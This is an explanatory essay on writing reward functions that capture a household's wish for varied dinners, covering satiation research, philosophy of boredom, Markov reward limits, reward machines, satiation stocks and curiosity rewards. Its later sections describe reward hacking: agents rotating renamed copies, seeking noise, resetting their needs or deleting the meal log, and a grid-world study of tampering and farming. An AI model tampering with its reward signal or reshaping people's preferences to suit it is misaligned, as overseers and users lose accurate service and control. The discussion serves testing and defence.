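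Two further studies found that the error was larger for more complex experiences, and that the new things people discovered the second time helped explain it. Someone who has seen a film once may feel they have seen all of it, but a second viewing reveals details they missed. A second taste of a plain biscuit probably reveals less. The findings therefore give some support to the defender of Mario Kart, but only for activities with enough in them to discover.

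The mistake can cost people money. In another of O'Brien's studies, participants watched a short virtual walking tour of a city and could then watch it again or see a new city. Chicago Booth reports that 92% chose the new city, and that most were willing to give up part of their participation payment, 12% on average, to avoid the repeat. In the situations O'Brien tested, repeating would have been at least as enjoyable as the new option.

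These results mostly concern a few repeats, often just one. They are a good reason to watch a film again, but provide little evidence about the hundredth viewing or a year of identical lunches. People also make the opposite mistake. Redden's review describes people who underestimated how soon they would tire of a new product, and others who chose a massage without breaks although breaks made it more enjoyable. A designer therefore can't correct for the bias by reducing every request for variety by a fixed amount.

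### Being bored and living a repetitive life

The evidence so far has concerned how much people enjoy things. But in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the mind that replays one perfect experience never gets bored. Anyone who thinks such a life is nearly worthless is judging its value, and the mind's reports of enjoyment don't settle whether that judgement is right.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about immortality. In his 1973 essay *The Makropulos case*, Bernard Williams argued that it is good that we are not immortal, because endless life would be meaningless. On the usual reading, his reason is that anyone who lived long enough would become intolerably bored.

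John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures. According to the summary in Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer accepts that some pleasures exhaust themselves, but argues that others can stay worth having forever if they are suitably spread out. He doesn't recommend repeating them mechanically. His view fits the findings on recovery, since a dish can stay enjoyable for years if the family doesn't eat it every night.

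Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, add that the claim can't be assessed until someone specifies which kinds of immortality and boredom it concerns. They also separate desires about one's own experiences, such as to eat a warm cookie, from desires about other people, such as for one's child to enjoy the cookie. Nearly all the experiments on satiation concern the first kind of desire, and they may not apply to the second. Parents who are pleased that their child got home safely today don't want something different to happen tomorrow. An assistant that treated all repeated good outcomes as less valuable would seriously misjudge what these parents want.

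Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, distinguishes boredom that misleads us from boredom that is accurate. Someone who watches *The Wizard of Oz* five times in a row may feel that it has nothing left to offer. If they enjoy it again a few months later, the feeling was wrong. By the hundredth viewing the feeling may be right, because they have exhausted everything they would find worthwhile in the film. Gorman worries that an immortal person could reach this point with the whole of life.

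Gorman doubts that pleasures such as good meals and kissing a spouse could give anyone a reason to go on living for billions of years, though many people who would welcome immortality say these would be enough. On Gorman's view, boredom depends on whether a person can find something interesting and worthwhile to do, which pleasant activities don't guarantee. Someone who thinks pleasure is reason enough to go on living will reject this step of the argument. Gorman concludes that some people might be able to enjoy an endless life, but that nobody is in a good position to know that they are one of them.

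Forgetting is a useful test of what someone objects to in repetition. Gorman imagines a patient who can no longer enjoy life, and a therapist whose only remedy is a pill that erases part of the patient's memory, so that old pleasures feel new. The pill solves the problem if the patient only dislikes feeling bored, but not if they think there is something futile about repeating the same pleasures. Gorman expects people to disagree about this. Some reread the Harry Potter books whenever they start to forget them, while others see no point in it.

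The same test applies to an assistant that serves lasagne every night. It could reduce the family's boredom by renaming the dish, distracting them during dinner or giving them something else to remember. The experiments on labels and memory suggest that methods like these can work. A family that wants only to enjoy its dinners might not object, especially if it knew what the assistant was doing. A family that thinks people ought to eat a range of things still wouldn't get what it wanted, and its ratings after each meal wouldn't reveal this. Someone would have to ask the family how it feels about a year of such dinners as well as how it liked tonight's.

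### What a specification has to settle

Suppose the family tells its assistant, "We'd like some variety at dinner." To turn this into a reward, the designer has to decide which dinners are alike, and in what respects. The family could rate several dishes, eat one of them, and rate them all again, as in the experiments on flavour and texture. That would show how far tiring of lasagne spreads to cannelloni or to pizza. The designer could not learn from these ratings whether the family finds a month of Italian food monotonous, and would have to ask them.

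The designer also needs to know how quickly each person tires of a dish and how quickly they recover, which may take anything from minutes to longer than three weeks. The two rates are separate, so someone who tires of curry quickly may still be ready for it again in two days. The yogurt study suggests that the first few repeats of an unfamiliar dish may need no penalty.

Some repetitions should be exempt, and a list of foods isn't enough to identify them. The family may want rice with most meals, pizza every Friday by tradition, and the same porridge on school mornings because it's quick. If the children start treating breakfast as a pleasure during the holidays, the exemption for porridge should end. An assistant can make this adjustment if it knows what each meal is for.

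Finally, the designer must decide whether the assistant should aim for the variety people predict they will want, the variety they choose at the time, or the variety they enjoy most. Galak and colleagues let students assemble a slideshow of 16 views from 12 beach photographs, either in advance or one at a time. When the views were 90 seconds apart, students who planned ahead chose 9.6 different photographs on average and rated the result −1.4 on a scale from −4 to 4. Those who chose as they went along chose 8.4 and rated it 1.0. With no gaps, the two groups gave almost the same ratings, so the pleasure of choosing for oneself doesn't explain the difference.

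Asking people what they remember may give yet another answer. The 1999 study of repeated songs found that people enjoyed repeating a preferred option more than switching for variety, but that their memories suggested the opposite. An assistant relying on a survey at the end of the month could therefore plan a more varied menu than one relying on ratings taken after each dinner. When these answers conflict, deciding which one an assistant should follow is partly a question of values, which more accurate measurement won't settle.

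Designers can make the same mistake when they guess what other people want. Read and Loewenstein describe a party whose host bought several kinds of good beer, presumably so that everyone would have a choice. The guests quickly finished the host's own favourite and left a lot of the others. She would have done better to buy only her favourite.

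## Writing a reward that remembers the past

To favour variety, the score for a dinner has to depend on what the family ate before. Scoring by the dish alone can't favour variety, and it isn't enough to let the score also depend on the situation, so that curry scores higher on some evenings than on others.

### What a memoryless reward can't express

A reward is Markovian, or memoryless, if it depends only on the current state and action. A state describes the system's situation, such as the day of the week and the contents of the fridge.

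Suppose a system passes through state 1 and then state 2, and goes left or right in each. The designer wants it to go once each way, in either order. Let r₁(L) be the reward for going left in state 1, and so on. If "left then right" and "right then left" are both optimal, they earn the same total M:

r₁(L) + r₂(R) = M

r₁(R) + r₂(L) = M

Adding these equations and regrouping the terms gives

[r₁(L) + r₂(L)] + [r₁(R) + r₂(R)] = 2M.

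The brackets contain the totals for "left then left" and "right then right". M is the highest possible total, so neither can exceed it, and both must equal M. The reward therefore gives the system no reason to avoid the two courses the designer wanted to exclude.

The same reasoning works when actions affect which state comes next. If two policies are both optimal, each takes an optimal action in every state it reaches. If they reach the same two states but take two actions in opposite orders, both actions are optimal in both states, and so is any combination of them. A family that wants lasagne one night and curry the other, in either order, therefore can't express this by scoring each dish separately for Friday and Saturday, because scores that make both orders optimal also make eating the same dish twice optimal.

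Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a task of this form as an example. They consider three ways in which a designer might describe a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy falls short
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions

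For each kind of description, there are provably environments and tasks for which no Markovian, or memoryless, reward works. In one example, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies do this, one for each direction, but no memoryless reward makes those four better than all the others. The problem therefore affects wishes for consistency as well as variety.

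To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, usually for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, Markovian rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but the designer must supply a full description of the environment.

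A memoryless reward can still produce a varied menu, for example by rewarding lasagne on even dates and curry on odd ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any policy that chooses one definite action in each state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. But following a timetable isn't the same as disliking repetition. If a neighbour brings round a lasagne on a curry night, the assistant will still serve lasagne the next evening.

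Skalse and Abate therefore set a stricter test, requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They argue that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones. Several kinds of preference fail this test.

One preference that depends on the past is for balance between goals. If an agent repeatedly chooses between two kinds of points and wants to maximize the smaller total, its best choice depends on what it has already collected. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward can combine several goals only as a weighted sum, which would let a large amount of one make up for having none of another.

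Diminishing returns cause a similar problem. A designer might want the total score G to count as its logarithm, so that each extra point matters less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward has such a total. If two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, one total is just the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. (The proof assumes that a reward one step later counts for at least half as much, which is true of nearly all practical systems.)

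Some preferences are about what is possible, such as always being able to return to the starting point. Similarly, a family might want to be able to eat something else tomorrow, even if it then chooses lasagne again. A designer who knows the kitchen in detail can write a reward for this preference, but in general no single reward works in every kitchen.

### Adding a memory to the state

The proof about left and right no longer applies if the system remembers its first move. State 2 then splits into "state 2 after left" and "state 2 after right", and the designer can give one point for changing direction and none for repeating the first move.

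In general, the designer adds a memory m to the ordinary state x. A fixed rule, m′ = f(m, x, a), updates the memory after each action a, and the reward becomes r(x, m, a). This reward depends on the past, but it is Markovian with respect to the pair (x, m), so standard learning methods work again. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, show that when the memory has finitely many states, an optimal policy needs only x and m as inputs. They also suggest that tasks with history-dependent rewards may be more common in practice than tasks without them.

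The policy must also have access to the memory. Otherwise, the assistant would lose points for repeating a dish without being able to tell which dish would be a repeat.

The simplest memory is a reward machine, which has a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that delivers coffee. The machine moves to a second state when the robot picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration on the way, the machine stops and gives no reward.

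A reward machine with three states can express the family's dislike of eating lasagne or curry two nights running:

| Machine state | Lasagne earns | Curry earns |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 8 |
| Lasagne last night | 5 | 8 |
| Curry last night | 9 | 4 |

After each dinner, the machine moves to the row for the dish the assistant just served.

This machine records only last night's dinner. If the family also rates a soup 7, the assistant will never serve it, because alternating the other two dishes already avoids every penalty. Recording more dinners would help, but the number of states grows quickly. With 20 dishes to choose from, a machine that records the last seven dinners exactly needs 20⁷ states, or 1.28 billion.

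A system can read a reward machine's rules and learn faster from them. After one lasagne dinner, for example, it can work out what the same dinner would have earned if the family had eaten curry the night before. But Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a finite machine can't count without an upper limit. It can, for instance, count up to ten servings and treat any further ones alike, which takes eleven states per dish.

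Ordinary reward machines also give a fixed reward for each event, whereas a family's rating of a second lasagne will vary from week to week. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to random rewards.

### Counters and decaying stocks

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) discusses counting reward automata, which Bester and colleagues introduced in 2024. These automata remove the upper limit by adding counters to reward machines. With two or more counters, such a machine can in principle carry out any computation. But the policy has to handle every combination of counter values, which slows learning. If each of 20 dishes had a counter running from 0 to 7, there would be up to 8²⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸, though many could never occur.

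Varricchione and colleagues propose a more modest addition, a stack, which works like a pile of notes where the machine can read only the top one. This suits a robot that has to retrace its path out of a maze, because it needs its most recent step first. It suits a preference for variety less well, because the note about last week's lasagne is buried under notes about every dinner since.

Counting automata also accept only yes-or-no observations, according to *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025). A counting automaton would therefore need a separate signal for every dish on the menu. The machines the paper describes can handle text and numbers, so they could record each dish by name.

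A decaying stock is a more compact memory. The designer keeps one number, the stock, for each dish, adds 1 when the assistant serves that dish, and multiplies every stock by a fraction such as 0.5 at the end of each evening. A dish has a high stock if the family ate it often or recently. The stocks don't preserve the exact order of past dinners, but 20 dishes need only 20 numbers.

These numbers can take infinitely many values, so the system can't list every possible state in a table. It has to plan with the formula or use an approximate method such as a neural network. Alternatively, the designer can shorten the memory. At a rate of 0.5, dinners more than ten nights ago add less than 0.001 in total to a dish's stock, so ignoring them makes almost no difference.

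### Satiation formulas from economics and marketing

Economists and marketing researchers have long used stocks like these to explain why people switch between products. *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior* (McAlister, 1981) keeps a stock for each attribute of a soft drink, such as sweetness. In a simplified example, a Coke has 9 units of caffeine and a Dr Pepper has 7, and half the stock disappears each day. Someone who drinks a Coke on Monday and another on Tuesday has a caffeine stock of 4.5 + 9 = 13.5. A Dr Pepper on Wednesday brings it to 6.75 + 7 = 13.75.

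Each person has an ideal stock of every attribute. A drink loses points for each attribute in proportion to

(current stock + amount in the drink − ideal stock)².

A sweet drink is therefore appealing when the sweetness stock is low and unappealing when it is high.

Jeuland's earlier model, from 1978, kept a separate stock for each brand. McAlister objects that in such a model, someone's desire for a Coke would be the same after four other colas as after four lemon-lime drinks. Keeping stocks of attributes instead avoids this problem. Spinach lasagne, for example, could be treated as sharing stocks of pasta, cheese and tomato with ordinary lasagne.

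McAlister tested the model on 36 business students, who recorded their soft drinks for 81 days and regularly ranked ten brands. After fitting the model to the first 50 days, McAlister used it to predict choices in the last 30. It did better than two versions of a model that treated every choice as independent.

McAlister got this result despite crudely assuming that half of the stock remains each day for every student and every attribute, because the fitting method couldn't estimate the fraction. The list of attributes was also incomplete. It included carbonation, calories, sweetness, thirst-quenching ability and popularity with others, but 72% of the students said they considered other things too, most often taste. The study is good evidence that past consumption helps predict choices, but weak evidence for any particular rate or list of attributes.

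Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, use a stock in a different way. If y is the stock and x is the amount consumed, the enjoyment is

v(y + x) − v(y), and afterwards y′ = γ(y + x).

Here γ is the fraction of the stock that carries over to the next period, and v is a curve that rises more and more slowly. If v is the square root and γ is 0.5, a first portion is worth 1 and a second portion in the next period is worth √1.5 − √0.5, or about 0.52.

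The formula gives sensible results when the timing changes. Eating two slices of cake at once should be worth about the same as eating them a few seconds apart, and in this model it is, because the stock hardly falls in a few seconds. A model that evaluates each period separately would rate the spaced slices higher, so an assistant could raise its score by splitting a meal into tiny courses. *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, which introduced the formula, notes that it gives the same results as the ordinary model when the periods are far enough apart for the stock to disappear.

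Baucells and Sarin also include habit. People get used to a certain level of consumption, r, which moves towards what they actually consume:

r′ = αx + (1 − α)r.

Only consumption above this level feels like a gain, and going without becomes unpleasant. In one example, a person chooses among three equally good activities, with γ at 0.2. If α is 0.01 or less, it is best to rotate all three. If α is 0.05, it is best to alternate two and never start the third. If α is 0.1 or more, it is best to repeat just one, which avoids forming a habit for the others. A designer who measures how quickly people tire of things but ignores how quickly they form habits could therefore give them more variety than is good for them.

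### Two activities that wear out

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, apply satiation stocks to bandit problems. Each option has a base value b, a stock s that starts at 0, a rate γ and a penalty weight w. Leaving out random noise, the rules are

reward = b − ws

s′ = γ(s + 1) if the system chooses the option, and s′ = γs if it doesn't.

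Different values of the rate and the weight can describe different people. With w = 20 and γ = 0.2, a dish loses 4 points on the night after the family eats it but only 0.8 the night after that. That would fit someone who tires of curry quickly and recovers quickly.

Suppose activity A has a base value of 10, activity B has a base value of 8, and both have γ = 0.5 and w = 4. If the system always chooses A, A's stock approaches 1, the solution of s = 0.5(s + 1), and the reward settles at 10 − 4 = 6.

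If the system alternates, each activity is used in one period and rested in the next. Its stock just before use then satisfies s = 0.25(s + 1), so s = 1/3. A gives a reward of 10 − 4/3 = 8.67 and B gives 8 − 4/3 = 6.67, for an average of 7.67. Alternating is much better than always choosing A, even though B has the lower base value.

With a penalty weight of w, always choosing A averages 10 − w and alternating averages 9 − w/3, so alternating is better only if w is greater than 1.5. An occasional B is worthwhile at lower weights, whenever w is greater than 1. Replacing a single A with B in a long run of A loses 2 points of base value, but it reduces the penalty by w immediately and by another w in total over the following periods, because A's stock takes time to build up again.

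Strict alternation isn't quite the best policy at w = 4 either:

| Policy | Long-run average |
|---|---|
| Always A | 6.00 |
| Choose at random, A 62.5% of the time | 7.13 |
| Repeat A, A, B | 7.62 |
| Alternate A and B | 7.67 |
| Repeat A, A, B, A, B, A, B | 7.68 |

A system that can't see the stocks or remember its own choices can do no better than the random policy. Access to the memory therefore adds about half a point per period in this example.

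A decaying stock can also make it worthwhile to include less popular activities. If the family adds an activity C with a base value of 7 and the same rate and weight, rotating all three averages 7.76, higher than anything in the table. Activity C is one point below the second choice, as the soup was, but the machine that remembered only last night's dinner never served the soup.

### Planning ahead

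The simplest way to act on such a reward is greedily, by choosing whatever earns the most right now. In the example above, a greedy system settles into A, A, B and loses little. It does worse at w = 1.8, where A's reward never falls below 8.2 and B's never rises above 8. The system therefore always chooses A and ends up averaging 8.2, when alternating would average 8.4. The reward correctly represents the value of variety, but the system doesn't look far enough ahead to benefit from it.

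Baucells and Sarin describe a similar case with ten periods and some habit formation. Choosing the activity that gives more in each period means choosing A all ten times, for a total of 3.91, while the best plan scores 4.16. In the second period, the best plan chooses B for 0.29 although A would give 0.42, because a break from A raises its value in the third period from 0.39 to 0.54. Alternating between A and B scores 4.12, nearly as much as the best plan, and requires no calculation.

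Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal if there is no noise and all the options have the same base value, rate and weight. The policy then goes through the options in a fixed cycle, and the system doesn't need to know the values. This would suit a playlist of songs that someone likes equally, but not most families' meals, because most families like some dishes more than others.

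Finding the best plan takes much more computation when options differ. With five options and 30 periods, there are 5³⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²¹. Liu and colleagues took 1,610 seconds to find the best one with optimisation software. They compared this with a look-ahead policy, which means planning a few periods, carrying out that plan and then planning the next few. Planning up to 15 periods ahead took less than two seconds and earned a similar total reward. An assistant that plans a week of dinners at a time could therefore get most of the benefit with little computation, at least if the family's tastes resemble the options in this test.

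### Learning how quickly someone tires

Liu and colleagues also show how a system can learn unknown rates and weights. Their method, Explore-Estimate-Plan, first chooses each option many times in a row. For activity A, the rewards without noise would be 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and so on. The first reward is the base value, because the stock starts at 0, and the later ones are lower by 2, 3, 3.5 and so on.

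If d is the drop at one step, the model implies that the next drop is

d′ = γd + γw.

This is a straight line, so the system can estimate it by ordinary regression. The drop goes from 0 to 2, then to 3, then to 3.5, which gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 2. The slope is γ, and dividing the intercept by the slope gives w = 4. If the rewards are noisy, the error after n repetitions shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The system then uses its estimates to plan ahead.

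The drawback is that the system has to bore people with repetition to learn how easily they get bored. The method spends about T^(2/3) of its T periods exploring. For a year of dinners with five dishes, that is about 51 evenings, with each dish served roughly ten evenings in a row. Liu and colleagues also consider exploring by cycling through the options, which a family would find easier to tolerate.

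Over T evenings, the method's total shortfall against a look-ahead planner that knows the true values grows no faster than T^(2/3) × log T, so the average shortfall per evening approaches zero as T increases. This guarantee holds only if people tire of things as the formula describes. Under the formula, repetition never increases enjoyment, which wasn't true of the people who came to like an unfamiliar yogurt.

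### Choosing the similarity, the rate and the weight

A designer can therefore represent the dislike of repetition with a few lines of arithmetic. It is much harder to choose the right numbers.

The example so far assumes that doing A has no effect on how tired someone is of B. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a diner who is sick of one restaurant's pizza will probably avoid another pizzeria too. A simple similarity measure is a number ρ between 0 and 1. Each use of one activity adds 1 to its own stock and ρ to the other's. If D is the difference between the two base values, alternating beats always choosing the better activity only when

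w > (D/2) × (1 − γ²) / [γ(1 − ρ)].

With D = 2, γ = 0.5 and ρ = 0, this gives the earlier threshold of 1.5. If ρ is 0.5, meaning the activities are half alike, the weight has to be greater than 3. If ρ is 0.8, which might describe lasagne and spinach lasagne, the weight has to be greater than 7.5. If ρ is 1, alternating is never the better choice, because switching activities counts as full repetition.

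At a weight of 4, the system alternates two dishes rather than always serving the better one if their similarity is 0.6, but not if it is 0.65. Few people could say which of these numbers describes lasagne and cannelloni. The designer could estimate ρ from ratings before and after a tasting, but 20 dishes form 190 pairs, and the estimates may differ for each member of the family. Using McAlister's attributes reduces the number of measurements but may leave out whatever makes two dishes feel alike.

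The rate γ matters just as much. With w = 4 and ρ = 0, the system prefers alternating to endless A only if γ is greater than about 0.24. If the true value is 0.5 but the designer sets it to 0.2, the system will choose endless A, even though the form of the reward and the weight are correct. A single rate may not be enough even for one person, who may recover from different things at very different speeds. *Everything in Moderation*, which studies the foundations of the satiation model, notes that researchers didn't know how to measure the starting stock or the rate of decay. It offers a method, but describes it as a proof of concept.

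The designer can get the weight from ratings if the family only wants to enjoy its dinners. If the family rates a second lasagne 2 points lower than the first, then γw = 2. If people enjoy every dinner but object to a repetitive year, their ratings would imply a weight of zero. The designer then has to ask them how much enjoyment they would give up for a more varied year, and choose a weight that makes the assistant accept the same trade.

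## Checking a hand-written variety term for failures

A variety term with a sensible rate and weight can still reward behaviour nobody wants. The system may repeat one thing in different colours, seek out randomness, erase the record of what it has served, or limit repetition that people depend on. Tests that take little effort can reveal these failures before the assistant cooks any meals.

### Copies that count as new

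In the earlier example, activity A has a base value of 10 and activity B has a base value of 8. Half of each stock carries over to the next period and the penalty weight is 4, so always choosing A averages 6 per period, while alternating between A and B averages 7.67. Suppose the menu lists A in four colours and the program keeps a separate stock for each.

If the system cycles through n copies, the stock of each copy just before use satisfies s = γⁿ(s + 1), so

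s = γⁿ/(1 − γⁿ).

With four copies and γ = 0.5, s is 1/15 and the average reward is 10 − 4/15 = 9.73. The system therefore drops B and rotates the colours. The person is still doing A every time, which is worth only 6 to them.

To test for this, the designer can add an exact duplicate of an activity under a new name and run the planner again. The duplicate offers people nothing new, so the best available score shouldn't change. In this example, the first duplicate raises that score by about a point.

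A similarity measure reduces the problem. If each use of one colour adds ρ to the stocks of the other three, rotating the colours averages 9.73 − 3.73ρ. Alternating A and B scores higher once ρ is above about 0.55. At ρ = 0.9, rotating the colours averages only 6.37, so the system goes back to alternating A and B. It would still change A's colour between uses because this adds about 0.06 to the average, but that does no harm.

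The designer can set ρ by hand only for copies they know about. A kitchen that renames its pasta bake every week, or a supplier that sells one sauce under five brands, will create copies the designer hasn't listed.

### Rewarding whatever is hard to predict

An older way to reward novelty doesn't need a list. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving a system a world model, which learns to predict what the system will observe next, and rewarding the system when the prediction is wrong. Unfamiliar things are hard to predict, so they bring a large reward at first. As the model improves, the reward shrinks and the system moves on to other things, which is the "boredom" of the title.

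Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried a modern version in 54 environments, mostly video games. The reward at each step was

‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖².

In this formula, x is what the agent sees, a is its action and x′ is what it sees next. The function φ is a neural network that condenses a picture into a list of features, and f is the agent's prediction of those features.

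This worked surprisingly well with no other reward. One version earned more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and in a large training run, an agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

The features in φ act as a similarity measure, which a change of colour can disrupt. After training on one daytime Mario level, agents with fixed random features could transfer their skills to another daytime level but not to one with night colours. Agents with learned features did better on the night level, but still found it harder than the other daytime level. The levels also differ in layout, but Burda and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the change in colour scheme. This case resembles Yudkowsky's example of a recoloured game level, which a person would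 soon recognise as the same game.

Randomness causes a more serious problem. Burda and colleagues built a maze with nine rooms and a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents with only that reward never reached the room, while agents with added curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. No model can predict a random channel, so the prediction error that curiosity rewards never goes away, and the agent can always produce more of it by changing the channel. The "noisy TV" drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

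An assistant rewarded for unpredictable dinners could earn that reward by choosing spices at random every night. The designer can check for this by adding a random, worthless option to the menu and counting how often the assistant picks it.

Schmidhuber addressed this problem in a second 1991 paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, which describes a system that is rewarded when its predictions become more reliable. Suppose the error in predicting a new recipe falls from 4 to 2 to 1, while the error for the random channel stays at 3. A system rewarded for error would get 3 from the channel every time, whereas one rewarded for the fall in error would get 2 and then 1 from the recipe, and nothing from the channel. In an artificial environment with random events, Schmidhuber's system could outperform earlier ones that trained their world models by methods such as random search.

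*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) covers several remedies that later researchers tried. In random network distillation, the agent predicts a fixed network's response to the current picture instead of predicting the next picture. Another method counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives less reward for frequent visits. Counting reliably avoided noisy TVs in small grid worlds, but it becomes impractical when nearly every state is unique. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to monitoring learning progress.

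None of these rewards can replace a satiation stock, because they are small or zero when someone returns to a familiar curry, even after a month's break.

### Resetting the system's needs

The stock has a weakness of its own. If the system can set A's stock to zero before every use, endless A scores 10 but is still worth 6. In a kitchen, this might only require deleting last night's lasagne from the log. Such interference is reward tampering, which means changing the reward signal, or what it reads, instead of doing the task. (Protecting the log wouldn't stop an assistant from working on the family instead, until they no longer minded repetition.)

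One possible defence is to limit how much the signal can ever pay, so that tampering with it gains little. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this defence in a pre-registered study, one that records its predictions before running the experiments. The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need h lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. At every step it grows by a small amount g, and it falls by an amount s when the relevant event happens:

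h′ = h + g − s × (1 if the event happens, otherwise 0), kept between 0 and 1.

The agent's drive D is the sum of the squares of its three needs, and the reward is the fall in drive, D(h) − D(h′). A need is the reverse of satiation, because it grows while the agent goes without something and shrinks when the agent gets it.

The total reward over T steps is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

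When the rewards are added up, all the terms between the first and last cancel. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and drive can't be negative, so the agent can't earn more than 0.75 in total, whatever it does. This cap holds even if the agent can reset its needs to zero, or if later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

Metoyer added this reward to the ordinary reward for completing a task in a small grid world. In both tasks, the agent had to pick up a key and unlock a door. It then had to reach a goal in the first task and pick up a ball in the second. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs. The agents learned with PPO, a standard training method, in separate runs with different random seeds.

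With the reset, the number of runs that solved the first task fell from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80, and the number that solved the second fell from 20 of 20 to 0 of 20.

Giving up was not optimal under this reward. An agent that fails the task can't earn more than 0.75. Metoyer searched for solutions on 200 layouts of each task and found one that earned more than this on every layout, at every growth rate used in training. Where agents could reset their needs, the agent in the best solutions found pressed the reset once or twice, still completed the task, and earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned only about 0.7 on the same layouts of the first task.

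The agents' choices stayed close to random, with no fixation on the reset button. In two of the four settings for the first task, they pressed it less often than a purely random agent would. The door stayed shut in most episodes: the agents got it open in 14% to 17% of them, although they had found the key in 73% to 92%. Even so, their needs stayed low and they collected 93–96% of the capped reward. Metoyer suggests that nearly random behaviour already earns most of the reward available from relieving the needs, and that this frequent reward obscures the rare one for reaching the goal. The study did not test this explanation.

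In one setting of the first task, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the task reward alone, and all 20 succeeded with the needs added. When the agent could reset those needs without penalty, only 1 of 20 succeeded. A penalty of 0.01 per reset raised this to 3 of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20 of 20, though the agents learned more slowly than those without a reset.

The right penalty for a reset depends on the scale of the reward. In the example with A and B, a penalty of 1 per reset would be too small, because repeating A endlessly with constant resets would still score 9.

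Metoyer grouped 94 registered predictions into 23 hypotheses, nine of which failed. One of the nine was that agents would keep tampering when the penalty for it was 0.1. Metoyer had expected about 3 of 20 runs to solve the task at that penalty, but all 20 did.

Metoyer also predicted that agents in the second task would farm, meaning they would repeat an event in the world to collect its reward, but the agents stopped farming during training. In the first task, some agents without a reset button had kept picking up the key and dropping it, and more did so when needs grew faster. At the usual training settings, none of 20 runs farmed at a growth rate of 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. A reward modelled on satiation had thus produced endless repetition, even though this was a poor strategy because the other two needs stayed near their maximum.

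The study has weaknesses. Metoyer reported when the predictions were fixed, but no outside service confirmed those times. The program also failed to detect doors opening during the first episode in each copy of the environment, and the effect on learning is unknown. Every run used nearly the same version of PPO, so a version that explores less or learns faster might not fail in this way.

In a small grid world, researchers can tell whether a failure comes from the reward or the learner. Metoyer could search for the shortest solution and compare its score with the agent's, which nobody could do for a real household. The experiments after the exploratory first round took under 13 hours of computing on one ordinary machine. They are enough to refute the claim that a cap makes a signal safe from tampering, because that takes only one counterexample.

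Grid-world tests can't show how often a household assistant would fail. A real system may lack a reset that is always available, and it may start with much more knowledge than an agent trained from scratch. The grid world also signals exactly when the agent has picked up a key. A kitchen assistant has to decide whether cannelloni counts as lasagne, so a grid world of this kind can't test the similarity measure.

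A designer can use the method on a particular assistant by training it twice, once with a protected log and once with a log it can easily edit. If the family rates the second version lower, the log needs better protection or a larger penalty for changing it.

### Penalising the wrong repetition

A variety term can also do harm when it works exactly as written. Suppose A is giving somebody their daily tablet and B is another job the assistant could do instead. With the same numbers as before, the pattern A, A, B, A, B, A, B scores higher than A every day, so the assistant gives the tablet on only four days out of seven.

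Safety checks are vulnerable for a similar reason. A smoke alarm that passes its test every week is predictable, so a reward for prediction error or learning progress gives the system no reason to keep testing it. Practice poses a different problem, because a stock that only lowers the value of repeats can't represent their later benefits. Playing scales may be dull today but make a piece playable next month.

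Whether people mind a repetition depends on its purpose, so it is safest to leave tablets and alarm tests out of the variety term. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) discusses a suitable method that Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2021. The system first brings every safety objective up to a set threshold, and only then tries to improve its other objectives. The assistant would plan the week's tablets first, then look for variety in the remaining time.

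A simple test is to list the repetitions that must continue, plan a simulated month, and check that each one happens whenever it is due. The designer should then repeat the test with larger penalty weights, because an exemption that works at only one weight may fail when somebody adjusts the menu.

A variety term can fail because its weight is too large, even when its scope is right. Suppose A and B are dinners again, an evening with no dinner scores 0, and somebody sets the weight to 40 instead of 4. Alternating A and B now averages −4.33. Serving each once every four nights, with no dinner on the other two, averages 3.17, so the assistant would prefer skipping dinner half the time to alternating the two dishes.

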